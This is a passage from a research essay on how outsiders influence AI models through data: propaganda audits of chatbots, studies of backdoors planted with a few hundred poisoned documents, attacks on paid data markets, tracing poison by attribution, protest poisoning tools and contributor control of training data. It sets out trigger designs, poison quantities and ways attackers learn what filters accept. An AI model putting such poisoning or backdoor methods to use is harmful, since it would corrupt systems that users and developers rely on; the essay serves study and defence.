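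### How the choice of questions changes the result

Audits of newer models also disagree. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately asked about claims with little or no mainstream coverage. One was the false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Asked about it eight times, Mistral Large sometimes found no evidence for the claim, sometimes attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, and sometimes presented it as fact.

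A study by the think tank Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda group separate from Pravda. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the group's claims. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test that used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

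| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, mostly on narrow claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one propaganda group | 3,000 from 5 models | Supporting or strengthening the claim | About 17% |
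| GDI, October 2026 | Claims chosen from data voids | 256 from 2 models | Repeating the claim, even while disputing it | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 on propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from what each study counted. In GDI's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, but often attributed them to a source or disputed them. Claude Sonnet 5 presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral Large did so in about 34%.

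The rate of false claims an audit finds depends heavily on the questions it asks. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of answers on data voids and 2% of answers on other topics. An audit that asks only about voids will report 40%, and one that divides its questions equally between voids and other topics will report 21%. If users ask about a void once in every 500 questions, they will see a false claim in about 2.1% of answers. All three figures are correct, but only the last describes ordinary use, and calculating it requires records of what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish such records in aggregate.

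The best evidence so far is that current chatbots usually resist this propaganda. Greene and Shapiro found that chatbots agreed with Kremlin narratives even less on ordinary questions about Ukraine than on questions drawn from propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false claims spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search results did worse, but still rejected most of them. Even if chatbots rarely repeat propaganda on average, they may still do so when someone asks about a village that only Russian state media have mentioned.

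### Answers without the sites

None of these percentages measures the Pravda network's own contribution. Measuring it for retrieval requires asking the same questions with the network's sites blocked. GDI ran a similar test on Claude, using an exclusion list of 191 sites that GDI considered hostile. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

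The network's copying of other sites may explain this result, because a chatbot that cannot read a Pravda page may find the same claim elsewhere. The network's own influence could therefore be close to zero even when chatbots cite it, like the leave-one-out score of a duplicated dataset. This influence would be greater where a developer has blocked RT and other original sources but not the copies. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains, so any list of blocked sites needs constant updating.

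### From a web archive to a model

To influence a model through training, an article has to enter a collection that developers use, pass the developers' filters, and change what the model says. DFRLab's 2026 study examined the first step in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies training data for many models. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up one in 50,000 items.

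The articles' presence in the archive doesn't show that any developer trained on them. To look for signs of training, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue the article word for word. DFRLab used the base version, which Meta had not yet trained to behave as a chatbot. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers tested other material instead.

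| Material | In Common Crawl | Could Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Most articles too recent to test |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, another Russian propaganda site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages in the samples checked | No |
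| Chinese state television press release | Yes | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because they load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The Chinese operators had therefore kept their articles out of the archive by accident.

The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained on at least one copy of that article. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have trained on its pages without memorising them.

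The evidence establishes only that the Pravda articles are in the archive. DFRLab goes further, concluding that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers. Even the RT result doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers about the claim, because a model can recite a text when given its opening and still answer that the claim is false when someone asks about it. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models with only a few hundred documents, but changing answers about a war that thousands of reliable articles cover may be much harder. Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda articles and one without, and comparing their answers.

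Developers can filter the archive without waiting for that test, because removing known Pravda pages before training costs far less than retraining a model later. DFRLab considers smaller developers and those releasing open models most at risk, because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them carefully.

### What the operator could learn

None of these investigations presents evidence that the operator tracks the network's effect on AI models. The operator's behaviour looks more like an attempt to publish as much as possible. It kept adding sites while existing ones remained barely usable, and its site for Basque speakers carried no news specific to Basque communities.

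Some measurements would be easy. Anyone can search Common Crawl's index to see how many of a site's pages it holds. The operator could also ask chatbots about its own claims every day, as GEO vendors do for clients, and record which pages the chatbots cite. Microsoft's citation reports could be especially useful to the network, because Copilot was the chatbot that linked to it most often in April 2025.

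With that information, the operator could stop translating everything and write mainly about the topics that reliable sources cover least. A smaller, better-targeted network would also be harder to detect, since researchers identified Pravda partly by how much it published. The operator would still find it difficult to measure its influence through training, because it would have to wait for a new model and then separate the effect of its own articles from that of the sources it copied.

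Accurate measurement could also hurt the operator, because its funders might stop paying if they learned that chatbots would give the same answers without Pravda. Until such measurement exists, the operator can cite a Western report that chatbots repeat Pravda's claims a third of the time as evidence of success, whether or not the network caused those answers.

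## Data poisoning when contributors are paid or scored

The Pravda network publishes millions of articles, but they have no proven effect on any model's training. A study from October 2025 found that 250 documents can change how a language model behaves if the attacker's aim is narrow enough. A scheme that scores or pays contributors may attract people with such an aim. The same scheme may also help the developer find out who supplied the harmful data.

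### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

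The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training data. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

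Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. One hundred were not enough at any model size, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

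The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. The hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This test is the closest to a scheme with paid contributors, because fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

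In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

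### What later studies found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous hidden behaviour, issuing a command of the attacker's choosing, would survive further training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

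With 0.1% of the early training text poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for 10.5%. Smaller models were less vulnerable to the ordinary trigger, with rates of 51.9% and 13.1%.

Clean training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% of the text in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single run that used the rare trigger. The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may need far more.

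*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how planted text would reach the training data. The researchers simulated leaving comments on web pages and passing those pages through the filters developers use. Most pages don't take comments, and the filters discard most of those that do. About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data.

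Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of false claims. They then trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, so larger models aren't more vulnerable to every kind of poison.

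### What a payment scheme offers an attacker

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting text they control into the training data at all, not the number of documents required. An open payment scheme could remove that difficulty, and its fees would help pay for the attack. A developer that buys documents intends to train on them, so an attacker might need to submit only 250 instead of trying 190,000 web pages. Limiting each account to 25 documents would help little if the attacker could open ten accounts.

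An attacker can use scores to learn whether the planted data took effect, especially if a service shows contributors how much they influenced particular answers. The attacker could then check their influence on answers to inputs that contain the trigger. Scores are most useful to the attacker before a model's release, because anyone can test a trigger directly once the model is public.

Dishonest contributors can use payments to learn what a filter accepts. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) simulated a paid form of federated learning, where sellers offer parameter changes and a broker pays for those that pass its filter. No such market operates at scale yet. One dishonest seller, which learned only whether each offer had earned money, took 11 to 20 rounds to work out what a filter called MartFL would accept. After that it sold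 about 60% of its offers, and had made up for the early rejections by about round 31. Another filter, FLTrust, accepted it from the start.

### Poison that keeps its full score

A contributor can plant a backdoor and still be paid for improving accuracy, because the backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each percentage point that a contributor's documents add to accuracy on 10,000 validation questions. If the model answers 8,000 correctly without the documents and 8,200 with them, the contributor earns $2,000.

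Now suppose the contributor hides a backdoor in the documents, with a trigger that appears in one of every million requests. There is a 99% chance that none of the validation questions contains the trigger, and the fee is then still $2,000. If one question does contain it and the model gets that question wrong, accuracy falls by 0.01 points and the fee by $10. On average, the backdoor therefore costs the contributor about 10 cents. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times a day.

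Replacing the simple before-and-after comparison with Data Shapley or Banzhaf values doesn't help, because those values are computed from the same validation questions. The developer could add questions that contain triggers, but would have to guess the triggers.

Experiments support this reasoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. *LAVA* (2023), which proposes a different way of valuing data, tested methods on a set of photographs after adding a trigger to 5% of them. Shapley-type methods and some others were much worse than the top two at finding the altered photographs. LAVA's own method measures how far an image lies from others with the same label, and the 20% of the data it ranked as most suspect contained at least 80% of the altered photographs.

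### Filters that stop the harm but still pay for it

Song and colleagues ask separately whether the model survives an attack and whether the attackers get paid. Security research usually treats these as one question. The table gives some of the results from their main tests, in which three of ten sellers planted a backdoor. Bulyan and Multi-Krum are filters that reject offers unlike the rest.

| Filter and data | Backdoor success | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
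|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, photographs | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust, photographs | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| MartFL, photographs | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| Bulyan, photographs | 33.0% | 72.4% | 97.8% |
| MartFL, hospital records | 100% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Multi-Krum, handwritten characters | 5.3% | 42.9% | 0% |

Only the last row shows a filter that blocked both the backdoor and the payment, and it also rejected more than half of the honest sellers. Bulyan weakened the backdoor on photographs, but it cut the model's accuracy from 46.3% to 10.7% and accepted nearly every malicious offer. Some other filters reduce the weight of suspicious offers but never reject a seller. One of these reduced the backdoor's success on handwritten characters to 9%, but all three attackers would still have been paid.

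The filters make these mistakes because they select for similarity. Malicious sellers can coordinate to make their offers alike, while an honest clinic with unusual patients looks like an outlier. When honest sellers added noise to protect privacy, FLTrust's acceptance rate for them fell from 99.7% to as low as 51%. Honest sellers who keep getting rejected will eventually leave, which gives the attackers a larger share of the market. Paying in proportion to each offer's trust score helped only slightly, since attackers made up 30% of the sellers and still took 24.6% of the money.

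These models were small classifiers, and the sellers sold parameter changes instead of documents, so the exact rates will not apply to a language model. But a developer buying text could make the same error if it pays for data when it passes a filter and reduces the data's influence later.

### Tracing a bad behaviour to its source

The main argument that measurement lowers the risk of poisoning is that a developer can also use attribution to trace a harmful output to the training data behind it. The developer ranks the data by its influence on that output and removes the highest-ranked documents. If it knows who supplied them, it can stop paying those contributors too.

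Most of the usual methods are bad at finding poisoned examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included a backdoor. Seven existing methods and variants, including influence functions, each placed at most about ten poisoned examples among the 100 they ranked as most responsible for the harmful output. A new method compares the model's internal activity on each example with its activity on the harmful output, instead of comparing parameter gradients. Its top 100 were almost all poisoned examples.

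*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the trigger caused wrong answers only in certain contexts and some harmless training examples also contained it. The scores below measure how well each method ranked poisoned examples above the rest, with 1 being perfect.

| Method | What it tried to explain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | The wrong answer itself | 0.87 |
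| TracIn | The whole response | 0.48 |
| LESS | Its best of four options | 0.21 |
| TRAK | Its best of four options | 0.19 |
| Random order | – | 0.11 |

TracIn adds up gradient comparisons from several points in training, and LESS is a related method for choosing training data. Removing the 10% of examples that the best version of TracIn ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. The same method was much less useful when it was used to explain the whole response, so a developer needs to know exactly which part of an output is wrong.

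Scoring the influence of fine-tuning data no longer takes much computing power. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They first checked whether harmful answers could be traced to insecure code, since training on such code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They then removed the 20% of a large dataset that best matched unsafe answers, which reduced the success of one attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%.

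Removing a fifth of a dataset may be a reasonable precaution, but withholding pay from everyone who supplied it would punish many innocent people. The problem is worse when poison is rare. In Li and colleagues' 2026 test, about a tenth of the examples were poisoned, judging by the score for a random order. Suppose instead that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a method flags all of them along with 0.1% of the others. It flags 100,250 documents, of which about one in 400 is poisoned. The developer can discard them all and lose only about 0.1% of the data, but has almost no evidence against any particular contributor.

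Tracing also cannot begin until somebody notices the behaviour, and a backdoor may stay hidden until its owner uses it. Some outputs may have no traceable source. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release about research at MIT, reports that pictures from image generators trained on large datasets often cannot be traced to any image or artist. A backdoor should be easier to trace because it depends on a small set of distinctive documents, but a false claim that appears in thousands of places may be no easier than the pictures.

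Finally, as with royalties, people can abuse the choice of attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about influence. A developer and its contributors could agree on the method in advance and require a further check, such as retraining without the suspect documents to see whether the behaviour disappears.

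### Deposits and delayed payment

Song and colleagues conclude that filters alone cannot secure such markets and call for economic deterrence or trusted hardware. The simplest deterrent is to hold a contributor's money until the developer has had time to find problems. Suppose F is the fee, D is a deposit, and q is the chance that the developer traces poison to the contributor before releasing either. If the attack is worth B to the attacker even when the developer later discovers it, poisoning pays when

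$$B > q\,(F + D)$$

Suppose a contributor is paid a $2,000 fee and could gain $5,000 from an attack. If the developer would catch the attacker 20% of the time, it has to hold $25,000 to make the attack unprofitable, which means keeping the fee and a $23,000 deposit. Few honest writers could afford that. If the developer would catch the attacker 80% of the time, it has to hold only $6,250, and the deposit falls to $4,250. Better tracing therefore makes a scheme safer and reduces the deposit that honest contributors must pay.

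If an honest contributor has a 1% chance of being falsely accused and losing their deposit, their expected loss is $250 on a $25,000 deposit and $62.50 on a $6,250 deposit. Delaying payment is also a problem, because a freelance writer may need the fee this month and a backdoor could take years to come to light. No deposit that contributors could afford would deter a government or a criminal group that expects to gain millions from an attack.

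Identity checks make these penalties harder to escape, because an excluded contributor cannot simply return under a new name. By contrast, someone who plants text on the open web today can stay anonymous and has no fee to lose.

Whether the overall risk of poisoning falls depends largely on what the paid data replaces. If a developer buys text from identified contributors and stops training on anonymous web pages, it closes an easy route for poison. If it adds the purchased text to the same web pages, attackers can use either source. An open scheme that accepts anonymous accounts, pays immediately and shows detailed scores would probably be more dangerous than no scheme, because it gives attackers access and feedback without requiring them to risk anything.

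### Creators who poison in protest

Some people poison data to protect their work or damage AI, and have no interest in a score. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which makes small changes to images so that models trained on them learn the wrong things. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface that is meant to do something similar for text that AI companies take without permission.

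Other tools trap crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty computer code (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

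The 250-document study inspired Poison Fountain, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, but it doesn't support the campaign's aim of making models worse in general. Souly and colleagues' models produced gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. General damage seems to depend on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's error on clean text grows with the poisoned share, roughly as a power law. A fixed amount of faulty code would therefore do less harm as training datasets grow, even if developers filtered none of it out.

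Protesters have had clearer success with AI search. A Reddit group about poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, and such groups once got a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI summary (AdNews, *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that Google's AI summaries described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Like other planted pages, these stunts changed search answers but not the models themselves. Wilkowski doubts that such methods amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

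Payment might satisfy some people who poison data. In a discussion of Poison Fountain on the forum Hacker News, one commenter compared poisoning to copy protection, because companies that take data without paying get poison instead of the real data. An illustrator who uses Nightshade because nobody asked permission or offered a fee could have no reason to continue after agreeing to a fair licence. The licence would also give the developer a clean copy of the work.

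Another commenter replied that Poison Fountain's website doesn't read that way, and its published statement does call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and announce a wish to damage it. People with that aim would not stop for a royalty, and some might join a payment scheme to get poisoned documents accepted. Paying people specifically to stop poisoning would also reward anyone who could credibly threaten to start.

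## Attribution-based control: contributors who can withdraw their data

A fee does not satisfy every contributor. A hospital, for example, might want its records to help doctors diagnose patients but not to help insurers set premiums. Under an ordinary licence, it has to allow every use or none before training, because the developer cannot easily remove the records from the model later. Attribution-based control lets contributors decide which model outputs their data may support. Some can use this right to refuse to bargain with the developer or to influence what the model tells people.

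### Why ordinary training prevents control

The design's main advocate is OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds software for using data without its owners having to hand it over. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* describes letting data owners choose which predictions their data supports, and letting users choose which sources to rely on. For example, someone asking about an illness could accept only peer-reviewed journals.

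OpenMined attributes today's lack of control to copying and addition. An owner who gives a developer a copy of their data cannot stop the developer from using it. Training then adds together the changes from every document, and the parts cannot be recovered from the sum, just as a total of 7 could come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, compare the result to a blender.

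The proposed remedy is to divide the model into sections. A shared section would learn what nobody owns, such as grammar and arithmetic, while facts and expertise would stay in a separate section for each source or in documents that the model retrieves. Owners could keep their sections on their own servers and accept or decline each request, perhaps charging a royalty for those they accept.

This plan assumes that networks can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source, divide the specific part by source, and combine the parts efficiently. OpenMined says all three assumptions still need testing. The promised gain in data is also uncertain. The "million times more data" in Trask and Strahm's title refers to everything the world has digitised. For text, OpenMined estimates about 3,500 times the largest training sets per year, mostly private messages that few people would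 share on any terms.

### FlexOlmo

The best working example comes from Ai2, an American non-profit research institute. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model from modules that different data owners could train separately. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a component called the router sends each piece of text to a few specialised modules. They built it as follows:

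1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. For each owner, they copied part of this model and trained the copy on the owner's data. The original stayed fixed beside it, so that every module learned to work with the same partner.
3. Each module also got its own entry in the router, a list of numbers describing the text it handles best.
4. They joined the modules and router entries into one model. Deleting a module and its entry removes that owner's data without any retraining.

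The seven "owners" were simulated, with datasets such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 across the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller version with three owners, partitioning did not lower the score at equal computing power. The partitioned model scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on all the data together. An unpartitioned model with twice the computing power scored 51.5.

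Shi and colleagues tested one withdrawal. Without the news module, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. Their other results suggest that some withdrawals would reduce the model's performance far more.

| Task | Public model | Trained further on matching data | Best result from another owner's data | All modules combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 | 80.7 |
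| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 | 62.2 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 | 48.5 |

The public model already writes news fairly well, so a news publisher has little leverage when it threatens to withdraw its data. The owner of the mathematics data has much more, because no other dataset is nearly as good for mathematics. The owner of the programming data is in between, because training on mathematics also teaches some programming.

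Partitioning makes such threats easy to assess. With seven owners there are only 128 possible combinations of modules, and testing each one requires no retraining. A developer could therefore calculate exact Shapley values for the modules and see in advance which departures would hurt performance, and the owners could do the same if the model is public.

FlexOlmo keeps contributors' data in separate modules but does not give contributors full control over them. Whoever runs the model decides whether to delete a module, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it. OpenMined proposes leaving each module with its owner and querying it over a network, which would make withdrawal immediate. A FlexOlmo module may also leak some of its data. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics dataset, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with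 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on the dataset.

### What a threat to leave is worth

Suppose a medical assistant earns its developer $10 million a year with hospital A's data, before the developer pays A, and $6 million without it. In a simple economic benchmark, two parties split the gain from a deal equally. A's fee then depends on what the developer could use instead.

| Substitute for A's data | Developer's profit without A | Loss if A leaves | A's fee |
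|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Hospital B's data, three quarters as useful, for $1 million | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Hospital B's data, equally useful, for $1 million | $9 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Equally useful public data | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

A's data is the same in every row. The right to withdraw mostly rewards contributors who are hard to replace, which may be because they kept careful records for years or just because they have a local monopoly on patients.

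Several irreplaceable contributors can also prevent a deal. Data Shapley would pay three such contributors a third of the value each, but any one of them can destroy all of it by withdrawing their data. If each insists on half, their demands add up to more than the total value, so no deal is possible.

Timing can strengthen a threat further. Suppose B's data is as useful as A's, but switching to it takes six months. If A leaves without warning, the developer earns $3 million in the first half of the year and $4.5 million in the second. Its loss in that year is $2.5 million instead of $1 million, and A's fee under the same rule rises from $0.5 million to $1.25 million. Economists call it hold-up when one side commits itself to a relationship and the other then demands better terms. The threat is strongest when an interruption would hurt the developer most, such as during an epidemic, when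 it would also harm patients.

### Supporting only flattering answers

A contributor can also stay in the system but withhold its data from particular questions. Suppose a drug company has run ten trials of a drug, six of which found that it worked. If the company allows only those six to be used for questions about whether the drug works, an assistant will find six successes in six trials. Every statement in its answer could be accurate, even though four trials are missing. This tactic leaves no false page to find, unlike the planted articles that GEO vendors publish.

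OpenMined's second kind of control helps only if users know what is missing from an answer. An assistant could list the sources that declined to support it, much as a newspaper reports that a company refused to comment. Contributors could also be required to set their rules by purpose, such as "research but not advertising", before seeing any questions.

The privacy technology affects how selective data owners can be. In OpenMined's paper, owners would decide case by case whether to contribute, whereas Trask and Strahm describe encrypted queries that owners cannot read. This encryption makes it harder for owners to refuse queries whose answers would be embarrassing, but it also prevents them from checking that each use is one they approved.

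### Data strikes

Most individuals achieve nothing by withdrawing their data on their own. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built image generators from components trained on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that they could remove an image's influence exactly by switching off every component trained on it. According to MIT's account of their later experiments, which used up to about 160,000 images, removing even all of one artist's images often left a generated picture unchanged. An artist in that position has no bargaining power, despite having the right to withdraw. It is unknown whether removing one contributor's data has as little effect on large language models.

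Contributors can try to solve this problem by acting together in a data strike. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, distinguish a strike from a boycott, in which people stop using a service. Strikers can keep using the service while withholding or deleting their data, so people who cannot afford an alternative can still take part. In simulations of recommender systems, which suggest films and other products, moderately sized strikes reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999.

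Some of that loss falls on the strikers, who no longer get personalised recommendations. Strikes also require a daunting number of people. Quartz describes a strike by 30% of Netflix users, or about 55 million people. Surveys that Vincent and colleagues cite found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had at some time bought or avoided a product for political reasons, but not all in the same campaign.

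A data strike needs fewer people if it is targeted. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) suggest recruiting unusually active users or withdrawing data about a single film genre. They add that deleting old data has little effect unless the company retrains or deletes its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete facial recognition models along with the photographs used to develop them. In a partitioned model, a strike would take effect as soon as the strikers' modules went offline.

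Contributors can also give their data to a competitor. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht call this conscious data contribution. Because extra data usually brings diminishing returns, the same data may help a small rival more than losing it hurts a large company.

### How a small group can steer a model

Far fewer people can have an effect if they coordinate changes to their data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied freelancers who want a platform's software to credit them with a particular skill. Those who coordinate put the same rare mark in their résumés so that the software learns to associate it with the skill.

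Let α be the group's share of the training data and ξ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. If the platform's classifier is the best possible for the data it receives, the chance that it gives a marked résumé the desired label is at least

$$1 - \Delta\,\xi\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Δ measures how much less likely the desired label is than the most likely label on marked résumés, and is at most 1. Even when Δ is 1, a group that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time if the mark appears in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés. If the mark appears in one in 100, the group must supply about 9% of the data for the same guarantee.

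Hardt and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained on 25,000 résumés to predict ten skills. Group members added an unusual dash after every twentieth word of their résumés. When they could change both the text and the skill label, fewer than 125 résumés (0.5%) were enough. When they could change only the text, they needed about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. This got the skill onto the software's list but did not reliably make it the top prediction.

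These results assume that everyone follows the same instructions and that the platform does not remove odd formatting. A dash that triggers a label is technically a backdoor, and it needs little data because its effect is narrow, like the backdoors in the 250-document study. A strike that aims to make a whole service worse needs many more people.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that mistakes within a group, especially wrong labels, weaken it, so a larger but less disciplined group may not do better. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied two groups acting on one system. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that most research still assumes a single group, although real movements are usually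 fragmented.

Such influence need not do much harm to others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that coordinated changes to playlists could promote chosen songs while largely preserving other listeners' recommendations. But the method works equally well for fans, underpaid workers or fraudsters. The separate modules that let contributors leave a partitioned model also make it easier to expel them, because a platform could test the model's predictions with a group's module switched off and exclude the group if it disliked the difference.

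Getting people to join is harder than one would expect from the percentages, because outsiders may share the benefits. In Hardt and colleagues' model, joining is worthwhile if the group's success exceeds c/(1 − γ), where c is the cost of joining as a fraction of the benefit from full success, and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. If joining costs 10% of the benefit and outsiders get 80% of it, people will join only once the group is more than 50% successful. If outsiders get 95%, nobody has a selfish reason to join.

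### Notice periods, minimum terms and data unions

Contracts can limit hold-up without removing the right to leave. In the hospital example, requiring six months' notice would give the developer time to switch to B's data, and A's fee would fall back from $1.25 million to $0.5 million. A minimum term would also protect a developer that has to build its service around one source. Developers can reduce the risk further by keeping a second source ready for essential data.

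Both safeguards could trap contributors. A patient whose records are leaking through a model's answers should not have to wait six months to withdraw them. A hospital that agreed to support diagnosis should be free to leave if the developer starts selling the service to insurers. A sensible contract would allow immediate withdrawal after a privacy breach or a change of purpose, and require notice when the dispute is about money.

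Data unions would address the opposite problem, that of people with too little power, by bargaining for many contributors at once. *Data Leverage* credits the idea to Posner and Weyl, and *Data Unions*, a law review essay, connects it with democratic control over information. A union could reduce free-riding by reserving its royalties for members.

OpenMined suggests that cryptography could let a group enforce its decisions by splitting control among the members. In its example, additive secret sharing, the key is the sum of pieces held by the members, and every piece is needed, so any one member could shut the system down. A scheme that needed only some of the pieces, such as 60 of 100, would prevent a single member from doing this.

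A union can also create a monopoly that makes hold-up profitable. If hospitals A and B, with equally useful data, bargain together, the developer has no substitute and their joint threat is worth $4 million a year. Under the equal split they would collect $2 million between them, whereas A alone could get only $0.5 million. The same arithmetic is the main argument for a union of thousands of illustrators who each have no influence, but it gives competition authorities a reason to object when two hospitals control all the data on a disease.

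## Raters and writers who aim at a model's values

Contributors can also shape a model's values, and so influence its answers, by rating those answers or publishing text the model will learn from. People who set out to do this are rewarded by the change in the model itself.

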